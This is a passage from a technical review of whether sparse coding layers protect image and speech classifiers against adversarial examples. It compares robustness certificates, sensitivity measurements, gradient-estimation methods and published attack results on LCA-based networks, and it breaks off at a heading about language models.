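If the other atoms stay silent, the old and new codes together use at most k atoms. The next step needs a limit on how strongly k atoms can cancel. The restricted isometry constant ηₖ provides one. It is the smallest number for which

(1 − ηₖ)|a|² ≤ |Φa|² ≤ (1 + ηₖ)|a|²

holds for every code a with at most k active atoms. Since the reconstruction moves by at most ε, the code moves by at most ε/√(1 − ηₖ). For two atoms with an overlap of 0.8, η₂ is 0.8 and the bound is 2.24ε. This is the same factor as in the table, so the bound is exact for a perturbation along the difference between the atoms.

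The last step concerns the classifier. Let m be its margin, and let c be the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The margin changes by at most c times the change in the code. Sulam and colleagues therefore proved that the answer stays the same for every perturbation whose length is no more than

min{ τₖ/2, m√(1 − ηₖ)/c }

Such a guarantee, called a robustness certificate, gives a lower bound on the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Rescaling the classifier's weights can't increase this bound, because doubling them doubles both m and c.

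Computing ηₖ is usually impractical, so Sulam and colleagues replaced it with the Babel function, the largest total overlap between one atom and any k − 1 others, which is at most (k − 1)μ. A larger k leaves a wider encoder gap, because it sets aside more of the atoms near the threshold, but it also allows more cancellation. They therefore computed the certificate for each k and kept the best result.

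They first checked it on artificial data with 120 atoms in 100 dimensions and a mutual coherence of 0.054. They discarded examples with small margins, so the classifier began with perfect accuracy. PGD changed none of the classifier's answers within the certified distance, and the certificate was somewhat loose.

Sulam and colleagues then trained two models with 256 atoms on MNIST, one with λ = 0.2 and one with λ = 0.3, and computed certificates for 200 test images. They plotted certified accuracy, the share of images that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given perturbation size, and judged the results comparable to those of randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing is a standard method that adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common answer. It works with any classifier, but it needs many evaluations per image and its guarantee has a small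 chance of being wrong. The sparse coding certificate is deterministic and takes little computation.

The encoder gap can't exceed λ, so the certificate can't exceed λ/2, which is 0.1 for the first model and 0.15 for the second. The theory assumes images with an l2 norm of at most 1, so for an image with norm 1 these limits are 10% and 15% of its norm. Raising λ would raise the limit, but the code would represent the image less accurately and the classifier would make more mistakes.

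### What the assumptions cost on real images

Earlier stability proofs needed stronger assumptions. In *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018) assumed that images are combinations of a few atoms, possibly over several layers. Under this assumption, they proved better stability for networks that solve a sparse coding problem at each layer than for networks that only filter and threshold. The assumption is hard to check on photographs. The encoder gap, by contrast, can be measured on each image. Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but reported certified accuracy only for MNIST.

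Even with a positive gap, the certificate isn't useful if the atoms overlap too much. The simple bound (k − 1)μ must stay below 1, which allows up to 19 atoms at the artificial data's coherence of μ = 0.054, but only two at μ = 0.9. The Babel function can give a tighter bound, but it also adds up the worst overlaps without accounting for cancellation between atoms.

Sulam and colleagues dealt with this by adding a training penalty that pushes the atoms towards right angles to each other. Their MNIST dictionary had 256 atoms for 784 pixels, so all the atoms could in principle be at right angles. If they were, no unit would inhibit any other, and the sparse code would equal the output of a feedforward layer with a soft threshold. The certificate is therefore strongest when there is no competition between units. The experiments don't include a feedforward layer for comparison, so they don't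 show that sparse coding moved any image farther from the decision boundary.

The penalty can't remove all overlap from a dictionary with more atoms than pixels. Convolutional dictionaries have further overlap because they repeat each atom at every position, and a smooth edge overlaps strongly with a copy of itself shifted by one pixel. Sulam and colleagues acknowledge that their coherence conditions may be too strict for convolutional dictionaries to meet.

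They also proved a bound on how well robustness carries over from training images to new ones. It requires an encoder gap greater than 2ε on every training image. If b is the largest possible loss, d the number of pixels, p the number of atoms and n the number of training images, the average loss under attack on new images differs from that on the training images by roughly

b · √((d + 1)p / n)

or less, apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms. For 256 atoms and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this is 1.83b before the logarithmic factors, which make it larger. The loss can never exceed b, so at this scale the bound says nothing about how the classifier will perform. The certificate doesn't have this problem because it applies to one image at a time.

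*Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) extends the analysis to other predictors with sparse representations. For each input and sparsity level, it defines a radius within which a local bound on sensitivity applies. If no units are required to stay inactive, the radius is unlimited, but the bound is the global one.

### Why a slightly bent digit can have a very different code

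Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, reached a much less favourable conclusion with the same kind of code. They trained 784 atoms on MNIST without labels and without a penalty on overlap. They then calculated how strongly the code responds to three kinds of very small change:

- **Noise:** independent random changes to every pixel.
- **Swap:** a step towards another image, usually of a different digit.
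- **Distortion:** a slight elastic warp that leaves the digit recognizable as the same one.

They measured the response to each change by dividing the length of the change in the code by the length of the change in the image. Across 4,000 samples, the codes responded most to distortions, less to swaps and least to noise. They also responded more to distortions than to swaps at all five values of λ tested. This order is wrong for classification, since a swap usually changes the correct answer and a distortion doesn't. The hidden layer of a small network trained to recognize digits responded more to swaps than to distortions.

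The cause is the overlap between atoms. The most similar atoms in the dictionary were often slightly displaced or distorted copies of the same stroke. When a stroke in the image moves a little, activity in the code must shift from one copy to the other, which is a change along the difference between two overlapping atoms. Luther and Seung derived a factor of 1/√(1 − c) for this direction, the same as in the two-atom example.

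Overlap between pairs of atoms explains only part of the sensitivity. The code for one digit used 122 atoms, and no two of them overlapped by more than about 0.6, which would give a factor of about 1.6. The largest factor for any direction was 6.33, which a single pair could produce only with an overlap of 0.975.

Larger groups of atoms can cancel much more completely than any pair within them. Suppose three atoms each have an overlap of −0.45 with the other two. Any pair amplifies a perturbation by a factor of at most 1.35. But all three atoms add up to a very short vector, and a perturbation in that direction grows by a factor of 3.16. The certificate's bound gives the same number, because (k − 1)μ is 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 and 1/√(1 − 0.9) is 3.16.

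The two papers are thus consistent. The bound by Sulam and colleagues grows with stronger cancellation, and Luther and Seung measured strong cancellation in a dictionary trained without a penalty on overlap. For their example digit, √(1 − ηₖ) was at most 0.158, the reciprocal of 6.33. With the same margin and classifier weights, the second part of the certificate would be less than a sixth of its value for orthogonal atoms. Luther and Seung also found that the restricted isometry property, which limits this kind of cancellation, was far from holding.

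The code has low sensitivity to random noise because, with 122 active atoms and 784 pixels, only about 16% of the noise energy lies in directions that affect it. The other 84% has no effect as long as the same atoms stay active. An attacker can put the whole perturbation into directions that affect the code, preferably the few that the code amplifies most.

Those directions also weaken the argument that an attacker would have to add visible strokes to change a sparse code. The most amplified direction for the example digit is a combination of active atoms, but it looked like fine noise because the atoms' strokes almost completely cancelled.

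Luther and Seung suggest that this insensitivity to noise is connected to the robustness that Paiton and colleagues reported for a classifier with an LCA layer, because adversarial perturbations of ordinary networks look like noise. This could explain why a sparse code resists a transfer attack from an ordinary network. It explains Paiton and colleagues' result less well, because their attack used the gradients of the LCA network itself.

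Luther and Seung tested how this sensitivity affects classification, though not under attack. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, did worse on sparse codes than on raw pixels, however many labels it had. A linear classifier did better on sparse codes when it had many labelled examples and worse when it had few. With enough labels, it can learn to give displaced copies of a stroke similar weights, so activity moving between them barely changes the score. Even then, sparse codes never did better than the output of a wide network with random weights.

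One way to limit the sensitivity without changing the atoms is to add a second penalty, λ₂|a|², to the sparse coding objective. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) combines this penalty with an adaptive sparseness penalty. The paper is about training networks to produce sparse descriptions of a language model's internal activity, not about attacks. It attributes instability to near-cancellation among active atoms and to overlap between active and silent ones.

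With λ₂ = 0.1, the factor for the difference between two atoms with an overlap of 0.8 falls from 2.24 to 1.12, which is the maximum for any set of atoms at this setting. But the penalty also shrinks the code, so a lower factor doesn't necessarily mean that images are farther from the decision boundary.

### Sparse coding throughout a network

The certificate covers a single sparse coding layer and a linear classifier. The extension to deep networks builds on the fact that an ordinary ReLU layer already performs one step of sparse coding. When a standard iterative algorithm starts from a code of zero, its first step computes ReLU(Bᵀx − λ), where x is the layer's input, the dictionary B supplies the filters and −λ is a negative bias. Further steps subtract the part of the input that the active units already reconstruct, as competition does in the LCA.

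Romano and colleagues proposed layered basis pursuit, in which each layer runs this process on the previous layer's output. Errors from one layer then feed into the next. Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020), in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the separate problems with a single one for the whole network:

minimize ½ Σⱼ |wⱼ₋₁ − Bⱼwⱼ|² + Σⱼ λⱼ|wⱼ|₁, with all activations non-negative

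The activations of layer j are wⱼ, and w₀ is the image. This method, called deep pursuit, updates each layer using input from the previous layer and feedback from the next. It also works with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past one or more later layers.

Cazenavette and colleagues treat all the network's weights as one large dictionary. A dictionary's minimum possible mutual coherence depends on its shape, and adding skip connections lowers this minimum. Training may still produce weights with a much higher coherence, but in their measurements, deep pursuit with skip connections had a lower coherence than the alternatives.

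On CIFAR-10, deep pursuit with skip connections was more accurate under attack than layered basis pursuit after only a few iterations. Without skip connections, it needed more iterations to reach a similar accuracy. But the only attack tested was one-step FGSM. The networks were also not exact sparse coders. They learned their step sizes for classification, and their reconstruction error rose again in the last few iterations. The stability proofs assume that the code minimizes the objective, so they don't apply to these networks.

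*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) later tested a related design with a stronger attack. It replaced every convolution in an 18-layer residual network with a sparse coding layer. The new network resisted random noise better than the original, but an adaptive PGD attack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.13%. Each layer solved a separate sparse coding problem, so this wasn't a test of deep pursuit, but it shows that using sparse coding at every layer doesn't guarantee robustness to adversarial attacks.

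### A bound for unrolled networks

Unrolling turns each step of an iterative algorithm into a network layer with trainable weights, as in LISTA. Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, proved a bound for an unrolled network that reconstructs images from incomplete measurements. The network uses soft thresholds and a learned transform meant to make images sparse, so it is closely related to sparse coding, but it is not a classifier.

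The bound concerns the difference between the network's average error under attack on its training images and on new ones. With L layers, a transform with N outputs and n training images, this difference grows roughly as

√( N · L · log ε / n )

The complete formula adds 1 inside the logarithm, so it also works for small ε. This bound grows much more slowly with depth and attack budget ε than earlier bounds for general networks, which multiply one factor per layer and grow in proportion to ε.

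The difference between training and test error can be small even when both errors are large. For one of Kouni's comparison networks on CIFAR-10, raising the attack budget from 0.1 to 1 increased the error under attack from 0.047 to 0.229 but reduced the difference between training and test error from 0.0055 to 0.0015.

Kouni also found that transforms with more outputs gave lower errors under FGSM. The bound increases with N, so it doesn't explain this improvement. At a budget of 0.1, the attack raised the error from 0.023 to 0.025 for the network with a large transform, and from 0.027 to 0.047 for the comparison network, whose transform had no redundancy. The two networks unroll different algorithms, so redundancy may not be the only reason for the gap.

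### Sparse weights are different from sparse codes

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) studies sparse principal component analysis (PCA). Ordinary PCA describes an image by its position along the directions in which the training images vary most. Each position is a weighted sum of all the pixels. Sparse PCA sets most of the weights to zero, and in the MNIST experiments it kept about 5% of them. The result is a fixed linear projection, y = Wx, whose outputs need not be sparse even though its weights are. It has no thresholds or competition between units.

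For a linear classifier with weights u on top of the projection, Steunou and colleagues derived an exact certificate. The smallest l-infinity perturbation that can change a two-class decision is

m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁

where m is the margin. For l2 perturbations, the l2 norm replaces the l1 norm. These are the earlier estimates of margin divided by gradient, which are exact here because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. They apply equally to ordinary PCA, so any advantage of sparse PCA has to come from a smaller norm or a larger margin.

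Sparsity can reduce the l1 norm considerably. If a component of length 1 spreads its weight evenly over 784 pixels, the absolute weights add up to 28. If it spreads its weight evenly over only 39 pixels, they add up to 6.2, so the same l-infinity budget can move its output less than a quarter as far. But the component also receives signal from fewer pixels, and Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't guarantee the margin.

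The argument doesn't work for l2 perturbations. Steunou and colleagues define both ordinary and sparse PCA with components of length 1. The components of ordinary PCA are also orthogonal, so projecting onto them never lengthens a perturbation, but those of sparse PCA may not be, in which case the projection can lengthen it.

In the experiments, a small network with two hidden layers classified the projected images, so the exact certificates don't apply. Under FGSM on MNIST with an l-infinity budget of 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At a budget of 0.2, it was close to chance with ordinary PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA. The advantage of sparse PCA was even clearer under PGD. Sparse PCA also did better at classifying greyscale photographs as airplanes or frogs.

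The differences under l2 attacks were smaller on MNIST, especially at low budgets. These attacks were also much weaker, since the l2 budget went up to only 0.2, whereas changing all 784 pixels by 0.2 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of 5.6. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, sparse PCA had only a slight advantage on the photographs.

A linear projection has no jumps or flat regions that could mask gradients, so the l-infinity gain on digits probably reflects a real change in the function the model computes. The gain likely arises because each component depends on fewer pixels, so an attacker with a fixed budget per pixel can change its value less.

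## Do sparse coding layers survive an attacker who knows about them?

Sparse coding layers stop many adversarial examples that an attacker computed without accounting for the layers. When the attacker does account for them, most of this protection disappears. In one set of speech tests, a network with a sparse coding layer did far worse than the same network without it.

### Attacks computed without the sparse layer

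In *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning Transferable Examples* (2018), Springer, Strauss and colleagues tested a network with several LCA layers and feedback from higher layers to lower ones. A linear classifier on the top layer decided whether a photograph showed the actress Halle Berry. For comparison, they adapted five standard convolutional networks to the same task. They used a multi-step version of FGSM to compute adversarial examples on one of the five, DenseNet121, and then tested these on the other networks, using 150 photographs.

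The other four convolutional networks did much worse on the attacked photographs than on photographs with equally strong random noise, while the sparse coding network's accuracy hardly changed. But all five convolutional networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they probably shared features that an attack on one could exploit in the rest. The sparse coding network had learned from different data, by reconstructing faces together with pictures of the people's names.

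Springer and colleagues also measured how much the attack changed the activations in each network's last hidden layer, relative to the normal variation of its units. The change was 0.05 for the sparse coding network and between 0.44 and 0.68 for three of the convolutional networks. It was only 0.08 for the fourth, InceptionV3, but that network's accuracy still fell, so a stable hidden layer is weak evidence of robustness.

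They estimated gradients for the sparse coding network by changing one pixel at a time and recording the effect, rather than computing them through the network. Adversarial examples built from these estimates fooled the network. They claim robustness only to transfer attacks and acknowledge in the paper's limitations section that the network is vulnerable to direct attacks.

Kim, Yarnall and colleagues (2019), in *A Neuromorphic Sparse Coding Defense to Adversarial Images*, used sparse coding to clean up images before passing them to an ordinary classifier. They replaced each CIFAR-10 image with its reconstruction from a sparse code. Their attack changed a single pixel, chosen by trial and error using only the classifier's output. On images that a 32-layer residual network had classified correctly, this attack alone reduced accuracy to 67.5%.

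Sparse coding recovered some of the lost accuracy. The amount barely depended on λ, even though raising λ cut the share of active units from about 25% to 3%. A slight blur recovered the most accuracy on this network, although it distorted the image more. Kim and colleagues left out gradient attacks because these often made CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable, but that problem justifies limiting the attack budget, not omitting the attacks.

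A year later, Kim, Rego and colleagues (2020) did use a gradient attack in *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples*. Their front end began with a model retina, whose cells inhibit their neighbours and fire partly at random. A sparse coding model of visual cortex then encoded and reconstructed the retina's output, and an ordinary 50-layer residual network classified the reconstruction. The researchers computed PGD examples on the classifier alone, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

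| Processing before the classifier | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 9.5% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 45.9% | 23.5% |
| Smoothing by total variation minimization | 40.8% | 25.3% |
| Model retina | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| Model retina and sparse coding | 48.8% | 35.4% |
| The same, with feedback from higher layers | 48.2% | 35.7% |

Most of the gain came from the retina, and sparse coding added about five points. JPEG compression, which was not designed as a defense, recovered more than half as much accuracy as the full model. Almost any processing that removes fine detail will disrupt a perturbation that the attacker tuned to the unprocessed image. Kim and colleagues describe their work as an argument for more research on biological vision, not as a comprehensive defense.

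### How much does the attacker lose by ignoring the front end?

*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to show how large the difference can be between a white-box attacker, who knows both the front end and the classifier, and a "semi-white box" attacker, who knows only the classifier. The front end describes an image with N pixels using N patterns at right angles to each other. It keeps the K largest coefficients, sets the others to zero and reconstructs the image. Since the patterns don't overlap, the front end selects coefficients without any competition between patterns to explain the image.

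Suppose the image consists of exactly K patterns and the perturbation doesn't change which ones the front end keeps. The signal then passes through intact, while the perturbation loses everything outside those K patterns. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, an attacker with an l-infinity budget of ε can change the score by the following amounts:

- **No front end:** ε‖w‖₁
- **Front end that the attacker ignores:** ε |sign(w) · Pw|
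- **Front end that the attacker knows:** ε‖Pw‖₁

P is the projection onto the K patterns. If the weights are random and independent, an attack that ignores the front end keeps on average K/N of its original effect. With N = 784 pixels and K = 16, this is about 2%.

An attacker who knows the front end keeps more of the attack's effect, by an amount that depends on the patterns. If each pattern spreads over the whole image, about √(K/N), or 14%, of the effect survives, seven times as much as when the attacker doesn't know the front end. If each pattern covers only four pixels evenly, at most about 4% survives. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues therefore recommend patterns with a small l1 norm.

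In this model the front end makes a functional change, because it shrinks the perturbation without shrinking the signal. But it is hard to stop an attacker from changing which coefficients are selected. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proved that the selection stays fixed if every retained coefficient exceeds 2ε times the largest l1 norm of any pattern. At ε = 0.1, this requires coefficients above 0.4 for the four-pixel patterns and above 5.6 for patterns spread over the whole image. A handwritten digit has an l2 norm of about 9, so it can have only two coefficients above 5.6. The model also assumes random weights, which a trained classifier doesn't have, so the actual shares may differ.

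### Three ways to compute a gradient through a sparse code

Attacking the whole system is harder when the code comes from a recurrent network such as an LCA. The attacker has three main options:

- **Unrolling** treats every iteration as a separate layer and passes the gradient back through all of them. It gives the exact gradient of the network as it actually runs, but the computer has to store every intermediate state.
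- **Implicit differentiation** uses only the final state. It assumes that the network has settled, so that a small change to the image must move the state to a new settled point. For a sparse code, this gives the formula with the inverse of the overlaps between active atoms.
- **Substitution**, as in BPDA, uses the gradient of a simpler function. For a layer that returns a sparse code, an attacker could use the feedforward drives.

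All three methods can give wrong estimates. In the earlier two-unit LCA, the overlap is 0.8 and the drives are 1.0 and 0.9. The table shows each method's estimate of how much unit 1's output changes per unit of drive if the defender stops the LCA at 5τ, before it has settled.

| Method | Increase in unit 1's drive | Increase in unit 2's drive |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling every step (exact) | 1.86 | −1.30 |
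| Implicit differentiation | 2.78 | −2.22 |
| Feedforward substitute | 1.00 | 0 |

Implicit differentiation overstates the competition between units because it assumes the competition has finished, while the real network stops earlier. The feedforward substitute leaves competition out, so it omits the way weakening one unit can raise its rival.

Unrolling fails if the attacker saves memory by following only some of the iterations. When the image is atom 1, unit 2 still has an output of 0.13 at 5τ and doesn't reach zero until about 11τ. An attacker who unrolled only the first 5τ of a longer run would try to manipulate a unit whose final output is zero and doesn't respond to small changes in the image.

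Even an exact gradient gives no information about a silent unit just below its threshold. Comparing a computed gradient with the measured effect of small changes to the image would reveal errors in the calculation, but not this limitation.

### A network that looked robust because it had not settled

Yang, Pang and Liu, in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, measured how much these errors can matter. These models apply one layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. An LCA also runs until its output settles, but the networks they tested did not use sparse coding.

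One such network was adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using implicit differentiation and only eight forward iterations. Its state never converged, and at every iteration, applying the layer once more would still have changed the state by more than 75% of its size.

| Attack on the unsettled network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.2% |
| PGD, 10 steps, implicit gradient | 80.0% |
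| PGD, 1,000 steps, implicit gradient | 80.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps, partly unrolled gradient | 37.1% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, partly unrolled gradient | 36.4% |
| Square Attack | 6.0% |

PGD with the implicit gradient made the network slightly more accurate. Yang and colleagues computed the partly unrolled gradient by running a few extra iterations from the final state and backpropagating through them. Attacking with this gradient removed more than half of the apparent robustness, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, removed nearly all of it. The training probably gave so little protection because it had relied on the same faulty gradients, as happened with k-WTA.

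Yang and colleagues then considered defenders who read out the network's state before it settles. The gradient at the final state poorly approximates the gradient at an earlier one, so they developed two ways to estimate intermediate gradients. One updates a gradient estimate with each forward iteration, and the other unrolls a few steps from an intermediate state.

For a network that ran for 50 iterations but whose defender used an early state, accuracy was 75.3% under PGD with the final-state gradient and 12.4% with the gradient from an intermediate state. Anyone attacking an LCA that stops after a fixed number of iterations also has to allow for the final-state gradient overstating its robustness.

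The settling process did not protect the network by itself. An equilibrium network with ordinary training classified 92.5% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

### A front end that keeps only signs

Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to make the code hard to change instead of relying on the attacker's ignorance. They learned a dictionary of 500 atoms for CIFAR-10 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, about ten atoms per input value. The front end does not solve the sparse coding problem for a new image. It encodes each patch in four steps:

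1. It computes the match between the patch and every atom.
2. It keeps the 50 strongest matches, whether positive or negative.
3. It drops each of these at random with a probability of 95%, so an average of 2.5 remain.
4. It sets a match to zero if it is weaker than a threshold, and otherwise keeps only its sign, multiplied by a fixed number for that atom.

A second network turns the codes back into an array the size of the image, and a standard classifier processes the result. The system repeats this ten times with different random choices and averages the classifier's outputs. Training uses no adversarial examples.

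An l-infinity attacker with budget ε can change the match with atom d by at most ε‖d‖₁, and Bakiskan and colleagues set the threshold to three times this amount. In units of ε‖d‖₁, the attacker can move a match by at most 1, so it can't reverse a sign, which would require moving the match from above 3 to below −3. It can still switch off a match between 3 and 4, or switch on one between 2 and 3. It can also change which matches are among the strongest 50, and the threshold doesn't prevent this when many matches are nearly equal.

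Bakiskan and colleagues put considerable effort into attacking their own system. Their white-box attack replaced the final threshold with a smooth function when computing gradients, and averaged over 40 random draws at each step. They also tried two transfer attacks, one from an adversarially trained classifier and one from a copy of their system that had the same encoder but a decoder trained to reproduce the original image.

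| Attack, l-infinity 8/255 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 80.1% |
| White-box PGD | 61.3% |
| Transfer from an adversarially trained classifier | 57.8% |
| Transfer from the modified copy | 39.5% |

Both transfer attacks did better than the white-box attack, so the white-box gradients must have been misleading. Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that a decoder trained to reproduce the image gives the attacker better guidance. Keeping only the 50 strongest matches may also contribute, because the gradient then carries no information about an atom that ranks 51st.

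The 39.5% is therefore an upper bound that a better attack might lower. The team's own adversarially trained networks reached 42.1% with Mądry and colleagues' method and 45.8% with TRADES. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the front end did better than these methods, with 65.5% against 53.3% and 59.5%. That comparison also depends on how well the transfer attack worked.

The front end still did much better than k-WTA, whose accuracy fell to zero without adversarial training. The wide threshold is a plausible reason. In *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021), the same group tested a sparse coding front end against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks and called it a promising general-purpose defense. Adversarial training tends to protect best against the kind of perturbation used in training, so a front end trained only on clean images could have an advantage against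 other kinds of perturbation.

### LCANets

*LCANets* (Teti, Kenyon and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of a true sparse coding layer. Earlier convolutional networks with a V1-like first stage, such as VOneNet, had appeared more robust than ordinary networks, but building them required recordings from neurons or a hand-designed model of V1. *LCANets* points out that these networks also left out sparsity and competition between neurons.

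An LCANet has an LCA as its first layer, followed by an ordinary convolutional network. The LCA learns its atoms from unlabelled data by reconstructing the input. Unlike the front ends of Kim and colleagues, the LCA passes its code to the next layer without turning it back into an image. The competition is also convolutional, meaning each atom can appear at any position and inhibits the atoms it overlaps.

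Teti and colleagues used two collections of videos of human actions, UCF-101 and HMDB-51, and CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared LCANets with ordinary residual networks, adversarially trained ones and versions of VOneNet. The main results were:

- **Unaltered inputs:** LCANets were about as accurate as standard networks.
- **Corruptions:** LCANets were significantly more accurate than standard networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur, fog and similar changes.
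- **Black-box attack:** On UCF-101, LCANets were competitive under an attack that estimates gradients from repeated queries to the model.
- **White-box attack:** On the same videos, LCANets were not robust to PGD with full knowledge of the network, including the LCA.

Teti and colleagues describe their attacks as the first made with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer in a convolutional network. They conclude that such layers "are not very robust to white-box attacks", contrary to earlier hypotheses. Their claim to be first is narrow, because Paiton and colleagues had already used gradients to attack a non-convolutional LCA.

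The white-box result is the most reliable of the four because a successful attack produces inputs that fool the network, while a failed attack may only mean that the attacker had poor gradients. White-box PGD also did better than the black-box attack, as expected when gradients are useful. The good black-box result therefore reflects how hard it was to find adversarial examples through queries, not how far they were from the original inputs. An attacker with a copy of the network or a better query method would not face the same difficulty.

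This doesn't necessarily contradict Paiton and colleagues, who found that attacks needed larger changes to fool networks with an LCA. They measured how large a change was needed, whereas Teti and colleagues measured accuracy at fixed limits on the change. If an ordinary network needed a change of 1/255 per pixel and an LCA network needed 2/255, the LCA would have doubled the required change, but both networks would fail completely at 8/255.

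The corruption result is also compatible with the white-box result. Luther and Seung found that sparse codes respond weakly to random noise but strongly to certain combinations of active atoms. Most corruptions rarely hit those combinations, but white-box PGD can search for them.

### LCANets for speech

Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *LCANets++*, applied the design to speech and asked whether more sparse coding layers would help. They used recordings of three words, "yes", "no" and "stop", each converted into a standard set of frequency measurements. The baseline was a small network with two convolutional layers. The LCANet had an LCA front end, and the LCANet++ replaced both convolutional layers with LCA layers, with batch normalization between them.

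The attacks changed the frequency measurements rather than the sound itself. The table gives accuracy in percent for increasing l-infinity budgets.

| Network | Attack | No attack | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | FGSM | 86.6 | 43.9 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary | PGD | 86.6 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| LCANet | FGSM | 93.9 | 26.1 | 12.3 | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| LCANet | PGD | 93.9 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
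| LCANet++ | FGSM | 95.0 | 67.9 | 41.8 | 41.7 | 41.4 |
| LCANet++ | PGD | 95.0 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |

At the smallest budget, PGD reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 38.2% and the LCANet's to 2.8%. The sparse coding layer made the network much easier to attack, even though the LCANet was more accurate on unaltered recordings. This agrees with the white-box result on videos.

LCANet++ appears far more robust, but its results look like gradient masking. From a budget of 0.016 upwards, one-step FGSM does more damage than PGD, by about 15 percentage points at the largest budget. Accuracy under PGD also falls only from 58.8% to 56.7% when the budget triples, whereas an effective attack should lower it much more. Gradients in this network pass through two settling processes, which gives errors more opportunity to build up. Dibbo and colleagues don't describe how they computed the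 gradients.

Their black-box attack can't resolve the question. They trained a substitute network on the target's answers and transferred adversarial examples from it. At a budget of 0.05, the three networks kept 86.0%, 88.0% and 90.5% accuracy. Random noise with a nominal strength of 0.05 left them with 85.6%, 88.3% and 90.0%. Since the attack did about as much harm as noise, it provides little evidence about how robust any of the networks is. It also missed nearly all the adversarial examples that PGD had found for the LCANet at a third of the budget.

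The attacks on LCANet++ were therefore nominally the same as those on the LCANet but apparently much less effective. A better test would be to run Square Attack on the network, or to substitute a smooth function for each LCA when computing gradients. Until someone does this, the 41.4% under FGSM is the better estimate at a budget of 0.03, though it is only an upper bound.

### Choosing the sparseness penalty after training

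SDNet, introduced in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition* (2022), replaces convolutions with sparse coding layers. Each layer solves a convolutional sparse coding problem, and training adjusts the dictionary for classification by passing gradients through the solution. SDNet matched the accuracy of standard networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while earlier sparse coding networks had been much less accurate.

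It seeks robustness by changing λ, the weight of the sparseness penalty, after training. A larger λ can leave more of a perturbation in the part of the input that the sparse code doesn't explain, but it also removes weak parts of the signal. The best λ therefore depends on the strength of the perturbation, and someone who knows that strength can choose λ accordingly.

That is reasonable for a camera whose noise level is known, but much less useful against an attacker, who chooses the perturbation after the defender has set λ and can compute it for that value. Dibbo and colleagues similarly object that this kind of robustness depended on knowing the exact attack in advance.

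There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of an LCANet against AutoAttack or a comparable set of attacks. The closest recent test is the adaptive PGD attack by Hou and colleagues in 2025, which defeated a residual network made of sparse coding layers. In the August 2025 journal version of their paper on faster LCAs, Kasenbacher and colleagues still describe convolutional LCAs as "highly effective for enhancing robustness" in image recognition. The evidence supports this for noise and other corruptions, but not for white-box attacks.

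Some newer claims of robustness concern a different threat. A 2024 paper by Dibbo, Teti and others examines sparse coding as a defense against model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct private training data. Stopping this attack would not show that a network resists adversarial examples.

### Adding a sparse layer to adversarial training

A sparse front end might still help when added to adversarial training. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggested this combination because their front end removes part of the perturbation before the classifier sees it, while adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive to what remains. Teti and colleagues tested an LCA front end with adversarially trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and reported significantly better accuracy under corruptions and attacks.

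PGD worked well through an LCA on the video task, so the layer doesn't always defeat gradient attacks, which is some reason to take this gain seriously. But that network was fragile, and even rough gradients can fool a fragile network. When adversarial training has moved the decision boundary farther away, the attacker needs more accurate gradients to reach it within the budget, so the same gradient errors could produce an apparent gain. The gain from MeanSparse, for example, disappeared under BPDA.

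A transfer attack from the adversarially trained network without the LCA would help show whether poor gradients explain the gain. A control network without inhibition would show whether competition contributes to it.

It also matters whether the front end is present during adversarial training. If it is, the training attack has to pass through it at every step. With ten PGD steps and an LCA that runs for 75 iterations, each training image requires 750 LCA iterations forward and as many backward. Using fewer iterations or approximate gradients would reduce the computation, but that is how Yang and colleagues' unsettled network ended up with 6% accuracy under Square Attack. If the front end is added after training, training takes less computation, but the classifier has learned to resist perturbations of images rather than of sparse codes.

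Yang and colleagues trained their better networks with partly unrolled gradients, so the networks did settle, and then attacked them with both final and intermediate gradients. The larger network kept 51.7% accuracy under the strongest of these attacks. An ordinary adversarially trained network of similar size had 52.2% under AutoAttack, so the settling process had little effect on robustness.

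## Do sparse layers protect language models?

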